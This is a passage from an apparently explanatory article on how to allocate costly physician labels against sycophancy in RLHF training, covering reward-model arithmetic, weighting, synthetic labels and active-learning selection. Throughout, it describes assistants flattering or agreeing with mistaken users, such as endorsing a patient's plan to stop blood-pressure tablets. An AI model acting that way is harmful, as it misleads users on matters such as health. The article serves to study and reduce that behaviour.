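# Where to spend scarce expert labels against sycophancy: training, reward-model correction or evaluation

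## What is being divided up, and why can experts not label everything?

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI assistant to agree with, validate or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice less sound. Suppose a patient writes that her blood pressure has been normal for a month, so she is going to stop taking her tablets. A sycophantic assistant would congratulate her on the readings and agree with her plan. A competent doctor would tell her that the tablets are probably why the readings are normal, and that she should speak to the prescriber before stopping.

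The patient will struggle to tell which reply is better, since the mistake is hers. That matters because developers train assistants partly on people's judgements of their answers, and most of those people are not doctors. An expert label is a judgement of a model's output by someone, other than the user, who is qualified in its subject. Such a label would usually catch the error, but expert labels are slow and expensive, and a training run produces far more answers than any panel of doctors could read. A developer who wants to use them against sycophancy has to decide which answers the experts see and how to use their judgements.

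### How comparisons become behaviour

Most assistants are trained with some version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the basic process into three steps. First, developers fine-tune a language model that can only continue text on examples of questions with good answers, until it answers questions. Second, they collect comparisons, in which the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one. They use many thousands of these picks to fit a reward model, which is a second language model altered to return a single number for any prompt and answer. Third, the assistant answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from where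 it started.

The usual recipe for fitting the reward model is the Bradley-Terry formula. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

The formula takes the exponential of each answer's score, and A's chance of winning is its exponential divided by the sum of the two. This chance depends only on the gap between the scores. With equal scores, each answer has a 50% chance. A gap of 1 means that raters pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. To fit the reward model, the developers compute the probability that the formula gives to the rater's actual choice in each comparison, take its negative logarithm as the loss, and adjust the model until the average loss stops falling. The loss is large when the rejected answer has the higher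 score.

No step in this procedure measures whether an answer is true. A comparison records only which answer the rater picked, not why. If raters pick the congratulatory answer, fitting raises the score of congratulatory answers.

The use of a reward model is also why a small number of labels matters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers can train the reward model on labelled examples and then use unlabelled ones to improve the assistant. Each label, right or wrong, therefore shifts the scores of many answers that no person ever reads.

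Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs. Others use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare outputs, often against a rubric (a checklist of what a good answer contains). *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes a physician's work at Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI laboratories. The experts agree on a rubric and grade the model's responses against it, and the laboratory trains the model to earn good grades. Reward models and LLM judges are both surrogates, scorers that cost less than experts and stand in for them during training. In mathematics or programming, a developer can often check the answer automatically instead, but there is no answer key for whether a particular patient should keep taking her tablets.

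### Why approval can reward agreement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments, 2,405 participants either imagined themselves in a dilemma where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, or discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. They rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones and were 13% more inclined to come back, although the same replies left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. A developer who trains on such ratings rewards agreement without intending to. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably happened already, and the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is the best-known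 suspected case. But the experiments did not train a model, and they concerned quarrels rather than medical questions, so the step from ratings to training is still an inference, though a small one.

### Who can judge an answer, and at what price

Feedback from end users costs a developer almost nothing. Users give it immediately and in enormous numbers, by clicking thumbs up or down or choosing between two replies, and they are the best judges of whether a reply was clear or was what they wanted. But they are unreliable on mistaken-user items, which are prompts where the user states a belief that a competent expert would call wrong, because the person rating the reply is the one who holds the mistaken belief.

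Paid lay raters have no stake in the user's belief, and they are still cheap. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a set of reward models, used fewer than 20 trained annotators, who spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair and labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. It puts the cost at $0.10 to $0.70 a pair, which is low partly because the project's own researchers did some of the work unpaid. Lambert gives a higher range of $1 to over $10 for a human preference label, compared with less than a cent for one from an AI model. Workers in the United States who rate Google's models told the Guardian that pay starts at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for "super raters" (quoted in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, 2025).

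Lay raters lack expert knowledge, but developers sometimes give them questions that require it. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, citing the Guardian, reports that raters with no special expertise had to verify medical guidance. A conscientious rater with a search engine will catch an invented drug, but she is much less likely to notice that fluent, confident advice about stopping a real drug is wrong for a particular patient.

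Physicians can recognise when advice that a textbook would support does not suit the patient at hand, but their time is expensive. Mercor's *Physician (Generalist) is no longer accepting applications*, a standing advertisement despite its title, offers $115 to $150 an hour for work that includes flagging such advice. Dagens PS, in *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, reports rates of $110 to $250 an hour across Mercor's physician network, compared with an average of $31 for AI trainers generally. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of how well language models triage patients, paid American physicians $200 an hour and others $125. Developers who hire through Mercor also pay the company's margin, which is perhaps a third on top of the physician's fee, based on the payouts and revenue that Dagens PS reports.

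The price of a label depends on the expert's hourly rate and how long the label takes, and that time varies greatly between published projects. For *ProMedical* (2026), a medical training dataset and benchmark, licensed physicians compared two answers to a question and checked them against a detailed rubric. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours writing 3,108 rubrics for grading clinical notes. For *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), physicians relabeled 7,034 medical comparisons and corrected rubrics that a language model had drafted. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of a medical benchmark, physicians wrote and reviewed 80 test cases.

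| Project | What one item involved | Physician time per item | Physician cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMedical | One comparison with rubric check | about 30 minutes | $58–$75 at Mercor's advertised $115–$150 an hour |
| Case-Specific Rubrics | One rubric | 17.7 minutes | $29.50 at $100 an hour |
| ClinAlign | Three preference labels, a rubric revision and an audit | 5.4 minutes | $2.16 at $24 an hour |
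| JHealthBench-L | One case, written by one physician and reviewed by two | 60 minutes (planned) | about 11,000 yen |

The ClinAlign figure is unusually low, and the hourly rate is only part of the reason. Five and a half minutes is very little time for three separate preference labels, a revised rubric and a second physician's audit. Either the reported 632 hours leave out part of the work or the physicians worked extremely fast, so a developer would be unwise to budget $2 an item. A more cautious estimate assumes 18 to 30 minutes at Mercor's advertised rates, or roughly $35 to $75 for one careful physician label.

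InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, used 33,000 prompts with comparisons to train its reward model and another 31,000 prompts for the final step, according to Lambert. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million preference pairs, so a thousand physician labels would cover 0.1% of them. Physicians would need 300,000 to 500,000 hours to label a million pairs and would earn $35 million to $75 million. Lay annotators would cost $100,000 to $700,000 at Skywork's prices, and an AI model would cost less than $10,000 at Lambert's price.

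The richest developers could afford the whole bill. Mercor pays its experts over $4 million a day, according to Dagens PS, so the bill is less than Mercor pays out in three weeks. The hours are a harder limit. The work would take 150 to 250 physicians a full year of full-time work, and Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, estimates that demand is three to four times what his company can supply.

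Timing is an even harder problem, because the assistant writes the answers that need scores during the last step of training, and the algorithm needs those scores before it can make its next adjustment. The LLM grader in *JHealthBench-L* made about 7,300 judgements an hour, each on one rubric criterion. With about 18 criteria per answer, that is roughly 400 answers an hour, compared with two or three for a physician. A surrogate therefore has to do nearly all the scoring during training, and experts can influence the assistant mainly through the surrogate.

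Physicians also make mistakes, and they often disagree with each other. Lyu and colleagues collected three physician labels for each comparison, on questions where ordinary users had already voted. The physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of items and split two to one on the rest, so any two of them agreed about 70% of the time. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was a moderate 0.47. Physicians matched the users' votes on 60 to 64% of items, only six to ten percentage points less often than they matched each other.

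That gap may well be wider on mistaken-user items, since Lyu and colleagues selected for medical content and not for users with false beliefs. It is still a reason not to treat one doctor's verdict as the truth. Lyu and colleagues took the majority of three labels, and the ProMedical team asked a third, senior physician when two disagreed. Both methods give better evidence per item but use more of the budget.

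### A budget of 1,000 labels

In this worked example, whose numbers are invented, a developer is building a medical-advice assistant and can afford 1,000 physician labels. Each label is one physician's judgement of one item. At the prices above, the labels cost $35,000 to $75,000 in fees and take 300 to 500 hours of work. If three physicians judge every item, the budget covers only 333 items.

The developer already has 10,000 lay comparisons on mistaken-user items. Each compares an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects her, and the lay raters chose the agreeing answer 6,000 times, or 60%. Suppose the developer fits a reward model to these comparisons alone, and agreement is the only difference between the answers that the model can detect. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when the model gives the agreeing answer a 60% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a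 score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of agreement. Even this mild lean could matter, because the assistant is trained to raise its score, and Lambert warns that such training is prone to overdoing whatever an imperfect score rewards.

The developer can use the physicians' time in four ways. It can add their labels to the training data of the reward model or the assistant (direct reward data). It can choose the items they label by a rule instead of at random, such as picking those on which lay raters or models disagree most (active learning). It can compare the surrogate's scores with physician labels on a sample and change the scores or the grading criteria until its scores match the labels (recalibration). Or it can keep the labels out of training and correction and use them only to measure how sycophantic the finished assistant is (held-out evaluation).

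## What do expert labels buy as direct training data?

The most direct use of 1,000 physician labels is to train the assistant on them. Holding them back for evaluation can measure the assistant's sycophancy but doesn't reduce it. To change the assistant's behaviour, the developer has to change either the examples it learns from or the scores it is trained to raise. Physicians can supply examples that the lay data lacks, since they would nearly always pick the correcting answer on prompts where the lay raters chose the agreeing one 60% of the time.

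A physician can also write the answer herself, which developers call a demonstration. This avoids a limit of comparisons, which can only rank answers the model has already produced. If both answers endorse a patient's plan to stop her blood-pressure tablets and one is just slightly warmer, the physician's choice between them gives the reward model no information about what a good doctor would have told the patient.

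### A thousand labels in a pool of eleven thousand

Suppose the physicians judge 1,000 new pairs and pick the agreeing answer in 5% of them, either by mistake or because the correcting answer has a worse fault. When the developer adds these comparisons to the 10,000 lay ones, the agreeing answer wins 6,050 of the 11,000, or 55%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap in favour of agreement falls from 0.41 to 0.20. The developer has spent $35,000 to $75,000, and the reward model still scores agreement higher.

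To find how many physician labels, n, would remove the lean entirely, set the votes for agreement equal to half the pool:

6,000 + 0.05n = 0.5 × (10,000 + n)

About 2,220 labels would be enough, and they would cost $78,000 to $167,000 at the same prices. Replacing lay votes is slightly more efficient than adding to them. If the physicians rejudge pairs from the lay data and the developer deletes the lay votes on those pairs, about 1,820 labels are enough. Asking three physicians about every pair makes the problem worse, because 1,000 labels then yield only 333 majority verdicts and leave agreement with 58% of the pool.

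The developer can also keep the 1,000 labels and give each one more weight. Normally every comparison contributes equally to the average loss. With a weight of about 2.2 on each physician comparison, the 1,000 labels contribute as much as 2,220 would at normal weight.

The 60% is an invented figure, but two public preference datasets come close to it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge to score how strongly answers in three such datasets validated the user. In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers compared answers as if they had written the requests themselves, the preferred answer was the more validating one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less validating one in 24.9%. Excluding ties, people preferred the more validating answer 59% of the time. The share was also 59% in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on models' answers,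 but only 52.5% in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Balancing a pool with a 52.5% lean would take about 550 physician labels.

Those percentages mix users who were right with users who were wrong. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, raters preferred the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and by 3 in HH-RLHF, but preferred the less agreeable one by 2 in Community Alignment. Because datasets differ this much, a developer should measure how far its own data favors agreement before paying physicians to correct it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also recommend reweighting the existing comparisons so that they don't concentrate the pressure to agree on prompts that call for correction. This requires no new comparisons, but someone still has to identify which users were wrong.

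### Why a neutral reward model is not enough

A pool at 50% gives a reward model that is indifferent between agreeing with a mistaken user and correcting her, which is a poor thing to have bought for $78,000. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses a parameter, β, for how hard training pushes the assistant towards high-scoring answers and away from where it started. In the simplest case there are only two possible answers, one agreeing and one correcting, and training runs all the way to its optimum. Then

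odds of agreeing after training = odds of agreeing before training × exp(β × score gap)

If an assistant agrees with mistaken users half the time and β is 5, the original gap of 0.41 raises its rate of agreement to 88%. The gap of 0.20 that remains after 1,000 physician labels raises it to 73%. With no gap, the rate stays at 50%, so a neutral reward model does not reduce sycophancy. To reduce it, the reward model has to score correction above agreement, which takes much heavier weights.

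| Weight on each physician label | Pool's preference for agreement | Score gap | Agreement after training | Effective number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No physician labels | 60% | +0.41 | 88% | 10,000 |
| 1 | 55% | +0.20 | 73% | 11,000 |
| 2.2 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 10,000 |
| 17.5 | 25% | −1.10 | 0.4% | 2,400 |
| 100 | 10% | −2.20 | below 0.01% | 1,200 |

The direction is right, but the tiny percentages aren't literal, since real assistants have more than two possible answers and real training stops short of the optimum. The last column shows the effective number of labels, which is the number of equally weighted labels that would give an average with the same precision. This standard measure from survey statistics is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. A weight of 2.2 barely reduces it. At 17.5, the developer's 11,000 labels are only as precise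 as 2,400 equally weighted ones, because the 1,000 physician labels dominate the result. Each physician's mistake then counts as much as 17 or 18 lay labels, and physicians often disagree with each other.

The other problem with a heavy weight is overfitting. A weight of 17.5 works much like showing the reward model each physician comparison 17 or 18 times. A large model can memorise accidental features of 1,000 pairs, such as the physicians' preference for short answers or for the phrase "speak to your doctor", and score answers on those features instead of on the advice. If every pair involves a mistaken user, the reward model may also learn to reward contradiction itself. It would then penalise an assistant for correctly telling a patient she is right. To prevent this, the developer has to use some of the labels on conversations in which the user is correct.

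When nobody knows which annotators to trust, an algorithm can learn how much weight to give each one. *REALM* (2026), a method for fine-tuning language models on noisy annotations, was tested with one reliable annotator and a growing number of near-random ones. As the near-random annotators increased, ordinary training on the pooled labels degraded towards chance. *REALM* kept concentrating weight on the reliable annotator and did better at every crowd size on all five datasets. But random errors largely cancel out, whereas the lay raters in the worked example lean the same way. An algorithm that had to infer reliability from the labels alone might well give the lay raters more weight than the physicians. The developer already knows who the physicians are, so there is no reason to have the algorithm infer it.

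This arithmetic assumes that agreement is the only difference the reward model can detect. A real reward model can also detect the subject of the question, so it may learn to reward correction on questions like those the physicians judged and keep rewarding agreement everywhere else. Then the labels would do more within medicine than one would expect from the 55% figure, but would help very little when a user has a mistaken belief about tax law.

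### A few good labels or many weak ones

An alternative to weighting is to drop the lay labels entirely. A reward model trained only on the physicians' comparisons would have a score gap of −2.94, strongly in favour of correction. But it would miss anything it could have learned about clear and useful answers from the 10,000 lay comparisons.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this trade-off on yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks, such as common-sense and reading questions. The good labels were the correct answers, while the weak labels came from a much smaller language model and, in the main set-up, cost a tenth as much. They trained Llama-3 8B on the weak labels and then on the good ones, dividing each budget in different ways. The table gives the best result for each budget, and the last column is calculated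 from their figures.

| Budget, in good labels | Best accuracy | Weak labels as a share of all labels | Share of money on good labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| 65 | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% | about 53% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% | about 96% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% | 100% |

A very small budget buys too few good labels to train on, so all the money should go on weak ones. Once there are enough weak labels for training to level off, more of them add little and good labels become worth buying. Above a certain budget, it is best to buy only good labels. Mallen and Belrose found that this pattern depended little on the exact price of a weak label. A budget that could buy 1,000 good labels is near the point where nearly all the money should go on them.

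Mallen and Belrose's result probably understates the case for quality on mistaken-user items. Weak labels helped in their experiments because they were right more often than not; in one experiment they were 70.2% accurate. The lay raters in the worked example pick the correcting answer 40% of the time, which is worse than chance, so more of their labels on these items would reinforce the error, however cheap they were. On ordinary prompts, lay raters do better than chance, so the trade-off Mallen and Belrose describe applies. It therefore makes sense to keep the lay labels on ordinary prompts and drop them on mistaken-user items, which removes most of the dilution without using any physician time. Some dilution may remain because, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, comparisons in which the user was right can still teach a reward model a general association between agreement and reward.

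Another alternative to pooling the labels is to train on them in sequence. Mallen and Belrose's model finished on good labels alone, so weak labels could not outweigh them at that stage. A developer could likewise fit the reward model to the lay comparisons first and the physicians' afterwards. Deciding how long to run the second stage is then the same judgement as deciding how heavily to weight the physicians' comparisons, with the same risk of overfitting.

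Larger models also needed fewer good labels. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, 256 or even 1,024 good examples did not reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B had learned, but they brought out most of what the 70B version had learned. Ten were enough for GPT-4o mini to reach 92%. Mallen and Belrose explain such results as elicitation, meaning that the model has already learned the answers from its original training text and the labels only teach it to give them. Sycophancy often looks like an elicitation problem. An assistant that congratulates the patient can usually explain, if asked neutrally, that the tablets are keeping her blood pressure down. If so, a large model may need far fewer physician labels than the pool arithmetic implies. However, Mallen and Belrose tested only yes-or-no classification, and they warn that it is unclear how closely their tasks resemble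 ones that challenge human experts.

### Should the physician choose an answer or write one?

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) provides the best evidence on demonstrations. It reports more than 1,000 fine-tuning experiments on models of under 10 billion parameters, using 100 to 20,000 examples divided between demonstrations and preference comparisons. The tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics. Below 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone did best. With more examples, the best mixtures shifted towards comparisons, often to about three for every demonstration. On three of the four tasks, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as training on 20,000, three quarters of them demonstrations.

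Leaving out demonstrations was a mistake, most clearly in mathematics. The untrained model often answered in a word or two, and comparisons alone did not teach it to show its working. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations before the comparisons fixed this and improved results on analytical tests by 15 to 20%.

The case for having physicians write answers is weaker for a medical assistant than for the models that Raghavendra and colleagues trained, even though a budget of 1,000 physician labels is right at the threshold. Their models had never learned to answer questions. A medical assistant already writes full replies in a suitable format, so it would not need much of what the early demonstrations taught. Raghavendra and colleagues also put a human demonstration at one to two times the cost of a comparison. At two to one, the physicians' budget buys 500 written answers instead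 of 1,000 judgements. At most of the price ratios they tried, comparisons were the better use of money after some initial demonstrations.

The exact split between demonstrations and comparisons may not matter much. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on the same four kinds of task and looked for all the splits that performed nearly as well as the best one. On most tasks, 55 to 75% of the range of possible splits came within 10% of the best performance. This acceptable range generally widened as models grew and as demonstrations became more expensive relative to comparisons. Part of the widening with model size arises because larger models score higher, and 10% of a higher score is a larger margin.

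Wang and colleagues suggest finding the range with a small model and using its midpoint. In their own runs, the split chosen this way was within 10% of the larger model's best in 97.1% of cases. The procedure is awkward for physician labels because it tests every split, from all comparisons to all demonstrations, at the full budget. The developer would have to buy a complete set of each, spending twice the budget before deciding how to divide it. Running the trial on cheap labels would avoid this, but it requires assuming that cheap and expert labels behave alike. Evidence is also lacking for the smaller budgets that matter here, because Wang and colleagues found results below 5,000 examples too erratic to draw conclusions from.

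Neither study measured sycophancy, and there is reason to expect that reinforcement learning could easily undo any reduction from demonstrations. Demonstrations set the assistant's initial behavior, which then changes according to the reward model. Suppose, generously, that 500 physician answers cut the assistant's agreement with mistaken users from 50% to 20%. Reinforcement learning with the original lay reward model, at a β of 5, would raise it to 65%. The reduction would last better if the developer also corrected the reward, or used the demonstrations after reinforcement learning instead of before it.

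### What the same money buys in synthetic labels

The budget for physicians' labels could also be spent on labels from AI models. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic preference data at equal spending. They priced a human comparison at $1.30, based on what an earlier project had paid crowdworkers. For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote conversations with two possible final answers, and a larger model voted 32 times on which was better. This cost about 1 cent per comparison for helpfulness and 2 cents for summarisation. They then trained three open base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5), first on the preferred answers as demonstrations and then on the pairs. They scored each trained model by how often another LLM judge preferred its answer to a reference answer.

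At small budgets, synthetic data improved the models much more than human data did. Most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars, after which performance levelled off or even fell. The same amount bought so few human comparisons that the models barely improved, and even $1,000 bought only 769. Banerjee and colleagues therefore added a $13,000 tier for human data, enough for 10,000 comparisons. At that budget, the best human data exceeded the synthetic peak on helpfulness for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summarisation, human data never matched the synthetic peak.

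One of the summarisation results suggests that training on a small expert set could make a model worse. Qwen won 41% of its comparisons before training on human examples, 20% after training on 230 of them, and 28% after 769. It needed about 6,000 to return to its original win rate. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that a small dataset can damage an ability the model already has before there is enough data to improve it. A polished medical assistant already has many abilities that could be damaged this way.

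Mixing the sources did not help either. With $13,000 to spend, Banerjee and colleagues put 95 to 99% into human data and the rest into synthetic data. No mixture beat the better pure source on average, and some did worse than both. On summarisation, Llama won 52 to 56% of comparisons when trained on the mixtures, compared with 59% on human data alone and 72% on synthetic data alone. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that mixing may dilute the better source. This is hard to avoid because synthetic data is so much cheaper. For helpfulness, even 1% of the money bought more synthetic comparisons than the other 99% bought human ones. They combined the data in a single run, so training on one source and then the other, as Mallen and Belrose did, might still help.

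The experiment is at best indirect evidence about using expert labels against sycophancy. It did not measure sycophancy, and its costs were based on lay labels, while a physician's label costs 27 to 58 times as much. The helpfulness judge was also instructed to give the ranking "that the majority of humans would give". That standard may favour agreement, so a model that had learned to correct mistaken users could have lost points for doing so.

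### Why not buy AI labels instead?

Even so, physician labels look like very poor value. At the lower price, 1,000 of them cost $35,000, which would buy 3.4 million synthetic comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated preferences, averaged 68.8 across its benchmarks, while two trained on Chatbot Arena's human votes averaged 62.5 and 61.7. The models trained on human votes were better at predicting human preferences, but that is a doubtful advantage when those preferences favor sycophancy. None of the benchmarks tested sycophancy.

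In the worked example, AI labels make the case against physician labels look even stronger. Suppose an AI labeller picks the agreeing answer on 30% of mistaken-user pairs, six times as often as a physician. Adding 5,000 of its labels to the lay pool would still lower the pool's rate to 50%, and would cost about $51 at Banerjee and colleagues' price. If the developer instead replaced all 10,000 lay comparisons with the AI's, the rate would be 30%, and adding 1,000 physician labels would lower it only to 28%.

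This argument depends on the assumed 30%. If the labeller picks the agreeing answer 55% of the time, no number of its labels will bring the pool below 55%. Random errors average out in a large dataset, but the reward model learns a shared bias more precisely with every batch. The labeller may have such a bias, because Cheng and colleagues found that leading models affirmed users' actions much more often than humans did, and a developer would choose its labellers from the same family of models. However, judging two answers is a different task from replying to a user, so the bias may not carry over in full.

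Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make an LLM judge favour sycophantic answers, and turned them into grading rubrics. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rubrics that emphasised these values and with paired rubrics that suppressed them. After 1,000 steps, the rubrics that emphasised the values had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than those that suppressed them. The effect was modest even though the researchers had chosen values likely to favour sycophancy, and randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. The study shows only that a well-meaning rubric can reward agreement.

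The same study also contains the best evidence for AI labellers. Its LLM judge first assesses whether the user's claim is valid, then classifies how the answer responds to it. The judge's verdicts on whether agreement was inappropriate matched the human majority on 92% of 299 examples and the verdicts of five experts on 93% of another 99. So a model that has to check the user's claim can spot sycophancy quite reliably, at least where it knows the truth, but a model that only has to pick the more helpful answer may not check the claim.

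Physicians' labels are therefore worth the price as training data only on pairs where the AI labeller misses the patient's mistake, or detects it and still picks the answer that agrees with her. In the blood-pressure tablets example, a current model would probably choose correctly for a cent. It is more likely to fail when the advice is right for most patients but wrong for the one asking. The developer cannot tell how often that happens until physicians have judged some of the same pairs.

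## Should experts label the items on which raters or models disagree?

Developers don't know which pairs of answers cheap labels get wrong, so they usually use disagreement as a proxy. When lay raters split over two answers, or two reward models rank them differently, at least one rater or model is presumably wrong, and a physician may be able to tell which.

Active learning applies this idea in rounds. The developer starts with a pool of unlabelled pairs and a reward model trained on existing labels. The reward model scores every pair, a selection rule ranks the pairs by how useful a label is likely to be, and physicians judge the top-ranked pairs. The developer then retrains the reward model on the new labels, rescores the remaining pairs and sends out the next batch. With 1,000 physician labels, this could mean five rounds of 200, each taking 60 to 100 hours of physicians' time. Rescoring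 between rounds matters because a label on one pair also changes the scores of similar pairs, which may then no longer need labels.

### How selection rules measure doubt

The simplest rules start from p, the probability the reward model gives to answer A beating answer B. Predictive entropy measures how unsure that prediction is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy peaks at 1 bit when p is 50%, and falls to 0.53 at 88% and 0.29 at 95%. Another rule picks near-ties, the pairs with the smallest gap |a − b| between scores. With a single Bradley-Terry model, both rules rank pairs in the same order, because p depends only on the gap. Some researchers instead apply entropy to the assistant, picking prompts to which it could give many different answers. That measures how varied its answers are rather than uncertainty about which one is better.

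A developer can also train several reward models, from different random starting points or on different samples of the labels, and look for pairs on which they diverge. If K models give gaps g₁ to g_K, with mean ḡ, the variance of the gaps is

σ² = [(g₁ − ḡ)² + … + (g_K − ḡ)²] / K

The formula has to use the gap between a model's scores for two answers, not the raw scores. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that adding the same number to the scores of all the answers to a prompt leaves a Bradley-Terry model's predictions unchanged. If one model scores two answers 2 and 1 and another scores them 7 and 6, both give the first answer a 73% chance of winning.

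Variance and near-ties can identify different pairs. For example, if five models all give a pair a gap of zero, it is a tie with no variance.

### Where selection beats chance

The largest savings come from a simulation. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) simulated noisy comparisons between 100 items with hidden quality values. Its best method favoured pairs whose outcome was close to even, by maximising p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one item beats the other. This method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairs fitted with a Bradley-Terry model needed more than 17,500 to produce a better ranking.

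A sevenfold saving would make 1,000 physician labels equivalent to 7,000, but the simulation favours active learning more than a real training run would. It repeatedly compares the same 100 items, so each well-chosen comparison helps to rank an item against all the others, whereas answers to different medical questions do not form a single ranking. The simulated raters also made only random errors, with no systematic bias towards agreement.

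Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, provide a theoretical reason to focus on near-ties. They consider d unrelated pairs, all but one of which have a true score gap of 1. The last has a much smaller gap, ε. Labels are noisy, and it takes roughly 1/ε² of them to tell a gap of ε from zero. A rule that always labels the pair with the widest confidence interval spreads its effort evenly, so it ends up buying about 1/ε² labels for every pair, or d/ε² in total. Zhao and Jun's rule instead picks the pair with the largest value of

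half-width of the confidence interval − |estimated gap|

This value turns negative once the interval excludes zero. The winner is then clear, and further labels can go elsewhere. The total falls to about d + 1/ε² labels. With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The method is elegant, but it moves labels from easy pairs to a pair whose better answer is preferred only 52.5% of the time. A patient would hardly care which of the two she received. Zhao and Jun measure success by whether the reward model ranks every pair correctly, and they leave open how much correct ranking improves the assistant trained on that model.

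*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested selection rules on actual language models and found nearly the opposite. Thirty open models answered each prompt, and an ensemble of small scoring networks estimated how good each answer was and how uncertain that estimate was. Each rule then chose two answers per prompt for an LLM judge to compare. Melikidze and colleagues used the resulting pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter assistant by direct preference optimisation and, separately, a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

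| What the rule looks for | Assistant, average of four benchmarks | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random pairs) | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertainty about which answer wins (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| One answer likely to be good and one likely to be bad (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible quality gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Training on the most uncertain pairs produced a worse assistant than training on random pairs. The rules that worked selected pairs with a wide gap in quality, and 5,000 to 10,000 of those pairs trained a better assistant than 60,000 random ones. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to clear contrasts giving a cleaner training signal than close calls. The reward-model column matters more to a developer correcting a reward model, and its differences are smaller. InfoMax's lead over random pairs there is 0.019, and Melikidze and colleagues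 treat anything under 0.02 as noise.

Their rules determined which answers to compare, not which prompts to label. The same approach to choosing answers applies when physicians do the labeling. A physician should see one answer that clearly endorses the patient's mistake and one that clearly corrects it.

An older study suggests that how the developer uses the labels matters more than how the items are selected. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, used about 1,700 labels from GPT to train a weak evaluator, which then labelled roughly nine times as many pairs. Training Llama 2 7B on those pairs improved it by over 1 percentage point on two benchmarks, whereas training directly on the GPT labels improved it by less than 0.1. Choosing the items to label for variety instead of at random added a further 0.3 to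 0.6 points on the MMLU knowledge test. The selection rule spread the labels out so that no item in the pool was far from a labelled one, and did not take disagreement into account.

### Random selection is a strong rival

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether active selection is worth the effort. It used online direct preference optimisation, in which the assistant keeps writing new answers during training and a judge labels pairs of them. Active selection picked prompts with high entropy in the assistant's answers, then the pairs with the widest gap in the reward implied by the assistant's own probabilities. Random selection used the same number of labels. The judges were three reward models and several versions of GPT-5, and the assistants had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters.

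Active selection gave no consistent advantage. When GPT-5-mini judged how harmless the answers were, random selection did better with all three assistants. Qwen3 1.7B beat its starting version 85% of the time after training on random pairs and 66% after training on actively selected ones. For Llama 3.2 3B the figures were 86% and 79%, and for Gemma 2B they were 69% and 65%.

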